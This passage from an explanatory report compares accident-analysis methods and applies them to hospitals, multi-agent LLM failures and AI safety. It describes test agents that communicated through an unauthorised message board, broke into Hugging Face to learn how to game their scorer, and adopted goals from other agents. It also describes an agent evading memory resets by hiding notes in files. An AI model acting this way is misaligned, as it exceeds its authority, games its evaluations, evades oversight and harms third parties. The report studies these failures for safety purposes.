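Hospitals have more experience using FRAM on observed work. *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients* compared a follow-up programme's written procedures with actual practice in three outpatient departments. The researchers read documents, interviewed and observed staff, and held feedback sessions.

*Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* examined how two hospitals managed blood-thinning drugs around operations. The researchers identified ten roles in the work as imagined, then interviewed eight staff at each hospital. The interviews added the ward physician and, at one hospital, the pharmacist, both of whom an analyst would have missed by relying on documents alone.

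Some hospital findings also resemble the problem of overloaded code reviewers. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* cites work by Schutijser and colleagues on medication double-checks, in which a second person confirms that a drug is correct. Staff skipped these checks or did them superficially because of time pressure, interruptions and a lack of resources. This makes it more plausible that code reviewers under pressure would do the same, though the evidence comes from nurses.

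FRAM studies that use this kind of observation to examine AI in everyday use are hard to find, but researchers have observed AI in hospitals with other methods. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) spent about 60 hours observing meetings, training and clinical work around a program that helps staff at a Danish hospital assess brain scans. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues) used a framework for assessing whether a new technology will be adopted and last. Neither approach maps how variation passes from one activity to another, but the Danish study shows that researchers can get access to such workplaces over several years.

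Software teams would be good subjects for a similar study, and Lund's *Functional Resonance Analysis* (2023) has already presented FRAM to engineers as a way to understand running systems. In his handbook, Hollnagel suggests interview questions that would suit code reviewers, such as how time pressure affects their work and what happens when staffing is short. A company's records could show how long each review took and whether the risk score arrived before the decision.

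Interviews would be less useful for learning whether the agent's explanations influence reviewers, because reviewers may not notice the effect. A company could test this by planting known flaws in some changes and giving half the reviewers the code without the explanations. If those reviewers found more flaws in the same time, the explanations would be making reviews less effective.

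## Systems made of several language-model agents

In the coding pipeline, people and monitoring programs check one agent's work, but some developers give most of a job, including the checking, to a group of agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with written instructions, a record of its conversation, and the ability to act, for example by using tools. A multi-agent system is a group of agents designed to work together. The agents in such a system send each other messages in ordinary language, whereas pricing agents affect one another only through prices.

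### How agents divide the work

An agent called an orchestrator often splits a job into smaller tasks, gives each task to a worker agent and collects the results, which another agent may check. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system, has five specialised agents, including an orchestrator, one that uses a web browser and one that reads files. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that systems of orchestrators and workers were in commercial use by 2025.

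In many systems one agent acts at a time, and its output becomes part of the next agent's input. Dividing the work lets agents specialise and keeps irrelevant material out of each agent's input. But an agent has only the information that its instructions, tools and messages provide, so the sender of a message has to judge what the recipient will need.

### Two ways to fail one job in ten

Suppose five agents each carry out one step of a job, and each gets its step right 98 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and any error ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. This is a component failure account, because in every failed job at least one agent got its step wrong.

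The natural remedy is to use better agents, or more of them. If three agents do each step and the system accepts the majority's answer, a step fails only when at least two are wrong. The chance of that is about 0.12 per cent, so the whole job succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a remedy of this kind, based on redundancy and consensus.

Suppose that every agent follows its instructions. A customer asks for a room for 40 people on 12 June, for under £500, with step-free access. The first agent's instructions are to pass on the date, the number of guests and the budget, so it leaves out the need for step-free access. The cheapest room that fits this summary is up a flight of stairs, and the second agent books it. The third agent checks the booking against the summary and approves it.

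If one request in ten includes an important condition that the summary has no place for, this system also fails one job in ten. Voting would not help, because three copies of the booking agent would read the same summary and choose the same room. Replacing the agents with perfect copies would not help either, so this is a component interaction accident by the working test. The remedy is to show the original request to the agent that checks the booking, or to have the booking agent ask about special requirements. A critic could still blame whoever wrote the first agent's instructions, as critics of the Mars lander blamed its software specification.

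Cemri and colleagues report a case in which an agent operating a phone app did not tell its supervising agent the required username format. The supervisor did not ask, and the task failed after several unsuccessful logins.

### 1,642 records of agents at work

That example comes from a collection of 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven multi-agent systems. The systems worked on programming, mathematical problems and general tasks such as finding information. In the researchers' tests, they failed between 41 and 87 per cent of the time.

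Six experts first read roughly 150 traces without a fixed list of failures to look for. Three experts then labelled 15 traces in three rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.79 on systems and tasks not used to develop the definitions, which is probably a better guide to how well the categories work elsewhere.

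The result was a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The percentages below are shares of all the failures recorded.

| Category | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting inconsistently with one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
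| Checking the result | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

OpenAI's o1, a language model, labelled most of the traces. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it missed 23 per cent of the failures they had found.

These categories do not separate component failures from interaction accidents. The most common failure listed under misalignment between agents is an agent acting inconsistently with its own reasoning, which happens inside a single agent. Withholding information, the closest match to the room booking, accounts for only 0.85 per cent of failures. But the labels mostly describe symptoms, so this figure does not show that interaction accidents are rare. Cemri and colleagues point out that information may be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost part of the conversation.

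The researchers also tried two repairs on ChatDev without changing the language model. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 per cent. Without such a check, ChatDev's reviewers had approved a chess program that compiled but did not work properly, because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

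Many tasks still failed after the repairs. Cemri and colleagues suspect that better language models will not be enough and that developers must also organise agents better. The repairs support the need for better organisation, but one of their comparisons weakens the claim that better models will not be enough. In MetaGPT, another system for writing software, GPT-4o produced 39 per cent fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even failures labelled as "design" depend heavily on the model. Both models are now old, and the shares in the table could be quite different for current ones.

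They could also differ for other arrangements. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private records and may serve different people. Some of their failures, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability, have no equivalent in the earlier list. Some failures on that list, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur in these systems.

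### Looking for the decisive error

When a run fails, developers usually want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this question into a task for language models, called automated failure attribution. The model reads the log of the failed run and names the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the "decisive error".

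A mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps so that they are correct too, would make the run succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the answer.

This is a linear accident model because it traces each failure to one first error. In the room booking, any of the three agents could have saved the job. The first could have mentioned the step-free access, the second could have asked about special requirements, and the third could have requested the original message. The rule would select the first agent, although that agent followed its instructions. A developer who corrected only the first agent's summary might never notice that the third agent had no way to check the booking against the customer's request.

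Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating 184 failed runs from 127 systems to create a set of correct answers. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations and discussed these until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always missed the right step.

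The methods were more useful for comparing many runs of one system. In Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That may be enough to help a developer decide which agent to improve first.

### When experts choose different steps

The low accuracy may be partly due to the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently annotate 289 runs and kept their disagreements. The experts differed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases.

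The experts often disagreed about which steps to blame because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One expert might expect the agents to start with a web search and see starting with a program as a fatal mistake, while another would consider it reasonable. The researchers therefore rank steps by how many experts blamed them, so that a developer can begin with the steps that every expert considers wrong.

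When In and colleagues sampled a language model's answers several times, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen and gave similar reasons. They conclude that the poor results on earlier tests were largely due to the tests' design. This is plausible, but a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass. All three experts could also miss the same weakness, especially one in the arrangement of the agents rather than in any single step.

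Most newer methods still look for one step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that maps how each step depends on earlier ones and traces spreading errors and repeated loops. It then tests whether correcting a suspected step would have saved the run. The paper claims the best accuracy so far for finding the exact step in the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected. *DCFA* (2026) allows for failures that no single correction can prevent, and in those cases defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would help most. This is an improvement, but the method still outputs only one step, so a developer who needs to make two repairs would learn about only one of them.

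### How errors spread

The arrangement of agents affects how far an error can spread. If an orchestrator accepts a false claim and sends it to nine workers, all ten agents have received it after one round of messages. In a chain of ten agents, the same claim must pass through nine handovers to reach the last agent, and an agent may notice the mistake at each one.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false claim like an infection and fits equations to its spread through several arrangements of agents. Errors quickly reached most of the system when messages went through a hub or when agents had many connections, and accumulated more slowly when communication was decentralised. The paper models contagion between agents, so it is not an epidemiological accident model like Reason's, which concerns weaknesses in layers of defence. Its results suggest checking claims at the hub before it sends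 them on.

Extra agents help less if they have the same weaknesses. Suppose four agents check a false claim and each recognises half of all false claims. If they miss claims independently, only one false claim in sixteen gets past all four, but if they run on the same language model and all recognise the same half, the other half get through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns about this kind of uniformity. It also cites a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. A linear accident model would work well there, since improving the planner would address the largest source of trouble.

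Different arrangements can also lead to different kinds of error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes individual cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In a chain, the last agents gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. When agents criticised one another's estimates, a correct minority view disappeared. When they had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint. These cases illustrate which errors to look for, but not how often they happen.

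A system's final score reveals little about how errors spread between agents, because a wrong answer may come from one uncorrected error or from several agents misleading one another. Researchers have therefore begun to insert errors deliberately and track them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) records whether later agents in a chain correct, weaken, preserve or amplify a false claim. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to faulty input and combines those measurements to predict how vulnerable the whole system is.

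If such predictions prove reliable, developers could find some dangerous combinations before running the full system, but they would still have to know which faulty inputs to try. In the room booking, the summary was accurate but incomplete, so a test that inserted only false statements would have missed the problem. This fits the view in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) that checking each component cannot replace checking the system as a whole.

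### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents in these studies were supposed to work together. In a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, by contrast, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. In July 2026, those agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these agents took part in the intrusion.

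The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) explains that their most common reason for joining the intrusion was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to their own tasks or access that the group could share. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents.

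The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version did not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The agents divided the work, and a few coordinated many others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent hesitated because it thought a planned action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part or objected to particular tactics.

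### Unsafe agents or an unsafe group?

There is strong evidence that individual agents behaved unsafely. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and the agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their assignment. Many had started trying to cheat before they found the message board. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it.

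By the working test, this was not a component interaction accident, because the agents violated their instructions, and agents that followed those instructions would not have attacked Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the same internal research model, so replacing a single agent would have changed little, and the part to replace was the model itself.

The agents did not meet their specification, because they violated explicit written instructions from OpenAI. Training had rewarded some violations by mistake, but that did not make those violations part of the specification. Even if the specification were whatever training rewarded, the isolation of the agents also failed, so at least one part still failed.

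Interaction explains the scale of the incident better than its origin. METR believes the group reached technical milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have. OpenAI lists four contributing patterns: getting high scores in unintended ways, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. The last two require more than one agent. Knight Capital's losses similarly began with a failed part and then spread through interactions with the rest of the market.

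It is harder to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the intrusion began, more than 90 per cent soon joined the intrusion. They may have followed one another, or they may have made the same choice independently because they were nearly identical and had similar problems. The figure also excludes most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, because they never used that message board.

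An experiment in a properly isolated setting could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give copies of the model the same impossible task. Some copies would work alone, some would have an empty message board, and some would have a board with messages urging them to cheat. If all three groups cheated equally often, the problem would be mainly in the model. If the copies that saw those messages cheated much more than the others, the messages would matter too.

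The evidence has limits. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, using a model that had taken part in the incident, and warns that some of the agents' errors probably remain. OpenAI set the period for the investigation, and the questions it agreed with METR did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

An investigator using a linear model might begin with the impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the reason to cheat, but an agent that cheats on an impossible task in a test could also cheat when a customer gives it one.

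An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would find several weak defences. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had also not applied some safeguards that it uses for customers. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion.

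An analyst using STAMP would ask why the warnings did not lead to action. One team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, so their process model lacked the most important fact. The analyst would recommend specifying who must receive such reports and who can stop a test, and OpenAI has since announced clearer rules on both. FRAM would be less suitable because the agents were deliberately evading controls.

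OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible, which addresses individual behaviour, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which addresses interaction. OpenAI will have to test agents in groups to find out whether the second change works, because an agent working alone receives no instructions from other agents.

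## Can systemic accident models be tested and used?

A STAMP analyst would ask why the warnings about OpenAI's agents did not lead to action, but could ask nearly the same question after any accident. Critics of systemic models therefore suspect that the models can fit any accident without explaining it. They also complain that analysts who use the same method often reach different findings, and that those findings may be too expensive and too diffuse to act on.

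### Accidents that always fit

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) describes STAMP as holding that accidents occur only when a system does not enforce its safety constraints. After a loss, an analyst can always find a constraint that somebody did not enforce or did not think of, and call that inadequate control. Because no accident could contradict the claim, it is closer to a definition than to an empirical finding.

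Perrow's theory has a different weakness. It predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents, but not when. If such a system runs safely for 20 years, a supporter can still say that its accident is yet to come. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow had also defined complexity and coupling too loosely for anyone to say which accidents were normal. In 2009, Leveson and colleagues criticised both Perrow's theory and research on high-reliability organisations for using ambiguous concepts.

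Perrow did not think his theory covered everything. Several researchers applied it to the 2008 financial crisis, but Min and Borch report that he rejected this reading and blamed human actions, such as wrongdoing by financiers. The dispute partly supports Hopkins, though, because experts who had read the same theory classified the same event differently. Wrongdoing doesn't settle whether the theory applies, since people can also cheat in a complex, tightly coupled market, as Sarao did.

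Researchers could test Perrow's theory by having people rate the complexity and coupling of many systems without knowing their accident records, then comparing the systems' accident rates. They would need many systems because even a plant with a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year has an 82 per cent chance of running for 20 years without one. A hundred such plants would have about 20 accidents in that time, so a clean record for all of them would be strong evidence against the 1 per cent estimate. Perrow gives no accident rate, so the test could show only whether the systems he considers dangerous have more accidents than others.

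The objection to STAMP is weaker if STAMP is a method for organising an inquiry, because such a method makes no predictions that could turn out wrong. It gives investigators questions to ask and, like a checklist, can be useful or useless but not true or false. The fair test is whether those questions lead to correct findings that other methods miss.

Individual findings can be wrong. Vecellio's suggestion that CME's five-second pause ended too soon was specific enough to check against the price record, which counts against it. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* gives other specific findings, from a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were warming the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas that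 was building up. Everyone believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, because tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

The findings about the outlet and the catalyst explain much more about the Moerdijk accident than "inadequate control" alone would, and an engineer or a chemist could check both findings. Leveson admits that some of the reasons for management's decisions can only be guessed from the accident report, so that part of her analysis is harder to test.

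### Predicting a fire at a fertiliser plant

STPA is easier to test than CAST because its analysts must name hazards before they know what went wrong. Leveson describes a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues that compared STPA with HAZOP, a method common in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team works through a plant's design and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or other condition differed from its intended value.

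Before a fertiliser plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide and produced 436 actions. The team missed a requirement to cut off the seal gas supply when another unit, the methanator, shut down, and this later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA to the same system using only information from before the plant opened. The STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

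This was a real test, because the STPA team could have missed the problem too. But it favored STPA, because the researchers chose a system in which HAZOP had already missed something. A fairer comparison would include plants that had an accident after an STPA analysis. It would also count false alarms, since a team that lists enough hazards will eventually list the right one. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist. She adds that many published ones used inexperienced STPA teams or very simple systems, which would make STPA look worse than it is.

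### How far analysts agree

If a method guides investigators well, two people who use it on the same accident should find roughly the same causes. Researchers have tested this for STAMP and for AcciMap, another systemic method. As Wong and Pawlicki explain, an AcciMap is a diagram that usually has six levels, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. The analyst places each contributing factor on a level and draws arrows to show how the factors affected one another.

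*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two STAMP analyses shared 65 per cent of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38 per cent. Analyses that used different methods shared as little as 8 per cent. An investigator's choice of method could therefore change most of the list of causes.

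The researchers conclude that a more structured method produces more reliable results. This is plausible, but with only two analyses for each method, the STAMP results may have been more consistent because the analysts were more alike. An earlier version of the comparison, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017), found that the recommendations reflected what each analyst knew and focused on.

A larger study supports the ranking but not the high figure. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) had 30 expert analysts use AcciMap, AcciNet (a newer systemic method) or STAMP in the form of CAST. The analyses took 180 hours and allowed 360 comparisons. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods, though analysts agreed with one another significantly more when they used CAST. The methods did not differ meaningfully in how well analysts agreed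 with their own earlier work.

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the measure. Suppose two analysts each choose 20 causes from a list of 100, and 10 of their choices are the same. They agree on 80 of the 100 causes, counting the 70 that neither chose. They share half of the causes each one chose, but only a third of those that at least one of them chose. Their score is 0.375 on Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected scale that Cemri and colleagues used for their experts' labels.

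Analysts can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they all blame the pilot and look no further. Hulme's *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose* therefore compares analysts' results with an expert reference analysis. AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet all had moderate results, which Hulme judged unsatisfactory. Hulme and Stanton found in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* that STPA and two other methods, which look for future risks, were only weakly to moderately stable and accurate at predicting them.

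These results are a good reason to distrust a systemic analysis done by one person. They do not show that linear investigations are more repeatable, because the comparisons of accident methods included only systemic ones. An organisation can also use the disagreement between analysts by having two people with different training work separately before comparing notes.

### The Grayrigg derailment

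On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger. Points are movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. The bars holding these rails in position had come loose and broken. A local manager was supposed to check the points five days before the derailment, having offered to combine a routine inspection with one of his own. He forgot to check them, and the records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

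Underwood and Waterson analysed the official accident report with three methods: STAMP, AcciMap and a version of the Swiss cheese model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses. With all three, they traced the accident from the broken bars back to maintenance standards, the management of Network Rail, which runs the track, and the role of the regulator. STAMP was best at showing who controlled whom and what information managers lacked. But it took about twice as long as either of the others, and its results filled several documents, while AcciMap and the ATSB model each produced a single diagram. The researchers thought the ATSB model might suit working investigators better and STAMP might suit academics.

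Underwood carried out the STAMP and ATSB analyses, Waterson did the AcciMap, and they settled differences by discussion, so this comparison does not measure repeatability. They rated STAMP and the ATSB model as moderately reliable and AcciMap as less so, but they describe these ratings as subjective.

The study may also understate what STAMP can add. The official report did not contain enough information to show whether changes at Network Rail since 2002 had made an accident more likely. An investigator who had used STAMP from the start might have asked for that information, although a lack of time or missing records could still have prevented an answer. The researchers also left out the last step of CAST, so the comparison cannot show which method leads to better recommendations. Because parts broke at Grayrigg, the case provides little evidence about accidents in which every part works.

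### In defence of the Swiss cheese model

The safety researchers Justin Larouzée and Jean-Christophe Le Coze argued in 2020 that critics of the Swiss cheese model often attack a simplified version of it. The familiar picture of an arrow passing through a row of holes suggests a chain of events. According to Underwood and Waterson, Reason and two colleagues said in 2006 that they had never meant the model to imply a strict sequence, and described an accident as several factors from different levels of an organisation coming together. In Reason's later versions, an accident can happen without an active failure by someone on the front line.

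Critics also complain that the model is vague about what the holes are and why they line up. Reason and his colleagues replied that they had not designed it as a detailed method of analysis. Others have since built such methods on it, including the ATSB, whose charts use arrows to show how one factor influenced another. An investigator could use such a chart to record that the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown may have weakened other exchanges, which the plain picture of cheese slices cannot show.

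This defence refutes the charge that the model reduces every accident to a chain. It also blurs the line between epidemiological and systemic models, and Underwood and Waterson describe the newer methods as an evolution, not a complete change. However, neither the ATSB chart nor the AcciMap showed how missing feedback had affected managers' decisions at Grayrigg. That omission would matter more for a recommender system, where missing information about videos nobody was shown explains much of the failure.

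The defence also has drawbacks. The more an investigator adds to the Swiss cheese model, the less of the result comes from the model itself. The model's great advantage is that people can understand and remember it quickly, and a chart with dozens of arrows loses some of that advantage.

### Cost and usefulness

Systemic methods require a lot of time and knowledge. *A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach for analyzing the factors influencing building collapse* describes STAMP as slow and dependent on highly expert analysts. According to the paper, STAMP also has no standard categories for causes, which makes it hard to combine many accidents into statistics. The lack of categories would matter more to a regulator with a thousand incident reports than to an investigator studying one disaster.

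The findings also do not always lead to a remedy. *Designing System Reforms* observes that studies using systemic methods have concentrated on how accidents happen instead of how to prevent them. In the Sewol comparison, the STAMP analyses produced recommendations for many levels of the system. That breadth is useful if each recommendation has an owner and a deadline, but a company that can afford only a few changes also needs to know which ones to choose.

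An older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), ranks failures. Analysts list the ways each part or step could fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. A failure that scores 8, 3 and 5 gets 120 and ranks above one that gets 60. STPA does not estimate likelihood, and FRAM has no accepted way to quantify variation. But an FMEA ranking can mislead, because a harmful interaction between two working parts gets no score if nobody has listed it as a failure.

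The best practical evidence for STPA from a software company comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two Google engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to study the reliability of a service. According to Google, an analysis done at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If the engineers spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five person-months, which is little work if an early analysis could have prevented those incidents.

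The claim depends on a judgement about what would have happened. Finding a defect prevents an incident only if somebody believes the finding and repairs the defect in time. The engineers may also have recognised some weaknesses more easily because the incidents had already occurred. Google could provide stronger evidence by applying STPA to half of a group of similar new services and comparing the number of incidents in each half over the next few years.

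### Trials on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three quite different AI systems. The first predicts sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands so that doctors can test for it earlier. The second, under development in Canada, chooses insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose. The third is a set of text-to-image programs that artists use to plan videos.

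The basic steps of STPA worked for all three, but the researchers had to adapt them to systems that are hard to inspect and whose outputs are hard to predict. The steps needed less adaptation for a simple statistical model than for an image generator. The researchers found that STPA helped them notice hazards that build up from several small problems, include social causes of harm, and trace each harm to someone who could reduce it. It also gave them a basis for watching for new hazards later.

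The effort varied widely between trials. For the sepsis program, the lead researcher relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper. The insulin system took eight months of monthly meetings, and the image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The researchers based their conclusions largely on their own experience of doing the analyses. They did not measure whether the systems became safer or whether another method would have found the same hazards.

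People who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning saw similar benefits and drawbacks. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 of them at six companies and introduced them to STPA and FMEA. The interviews suggested that both methods could usefully structure risk assessment but would be difficult to fit into a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions, mostly from interviews of about an hour, so they are better evidence of willingness to try the methods than of results.

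Mylius tried STPA on an imagined AI company that uses an agent it does not fully trust to do research on its own code. Software resets the agent's memory between tasks to prevent it from carrying out a plan over several of them. The analysis found that the agent could get round this safeguard by hiding notes in the company's files and reading them after the reset. The reset and the file storage would both be working as designed. A company could act on a finding this specific, for instance by giving the agent a clean copy of the files for each task.

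Mylius's list also included the hazard that an agent might create unauthorised communication channels, which OpenAI's agents did less than a year later. This is only weak evidence of foresight, because the list had 18 hazards and no estimate of how likely each one was. Mylius recommends STPA as a check on the methods AI companies already use, which is reasonable given this evidence.

STPA may be harder to apply to groups of agents and to markets. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to develop prompts that help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. The paper acknowledges that its framework does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or without a single controller. An analyst can still observe that nobody is in control, as in the pharmacy case, but then has to recommend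 a new authority or rule, and somebody needs the power to introduce it.

### When the analysis becomes the goal

A company can also complete an analysis and learn little from it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations may treat risk management as an end in itself, without checking whether it reduces risk. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They call some audits and documentation of AI models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They favour analysing whole systems, but their warning also applies to STPA, because a company could fill in every table and present the result as proof of safety.

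An earlier success can create the same false confidence. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, nobody told the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

To handle changes of this kind, Leveson proposes recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and monitoring whether they remain true. At Moerdijk, this would have meant retesting the catalyst whenever its composition changed.
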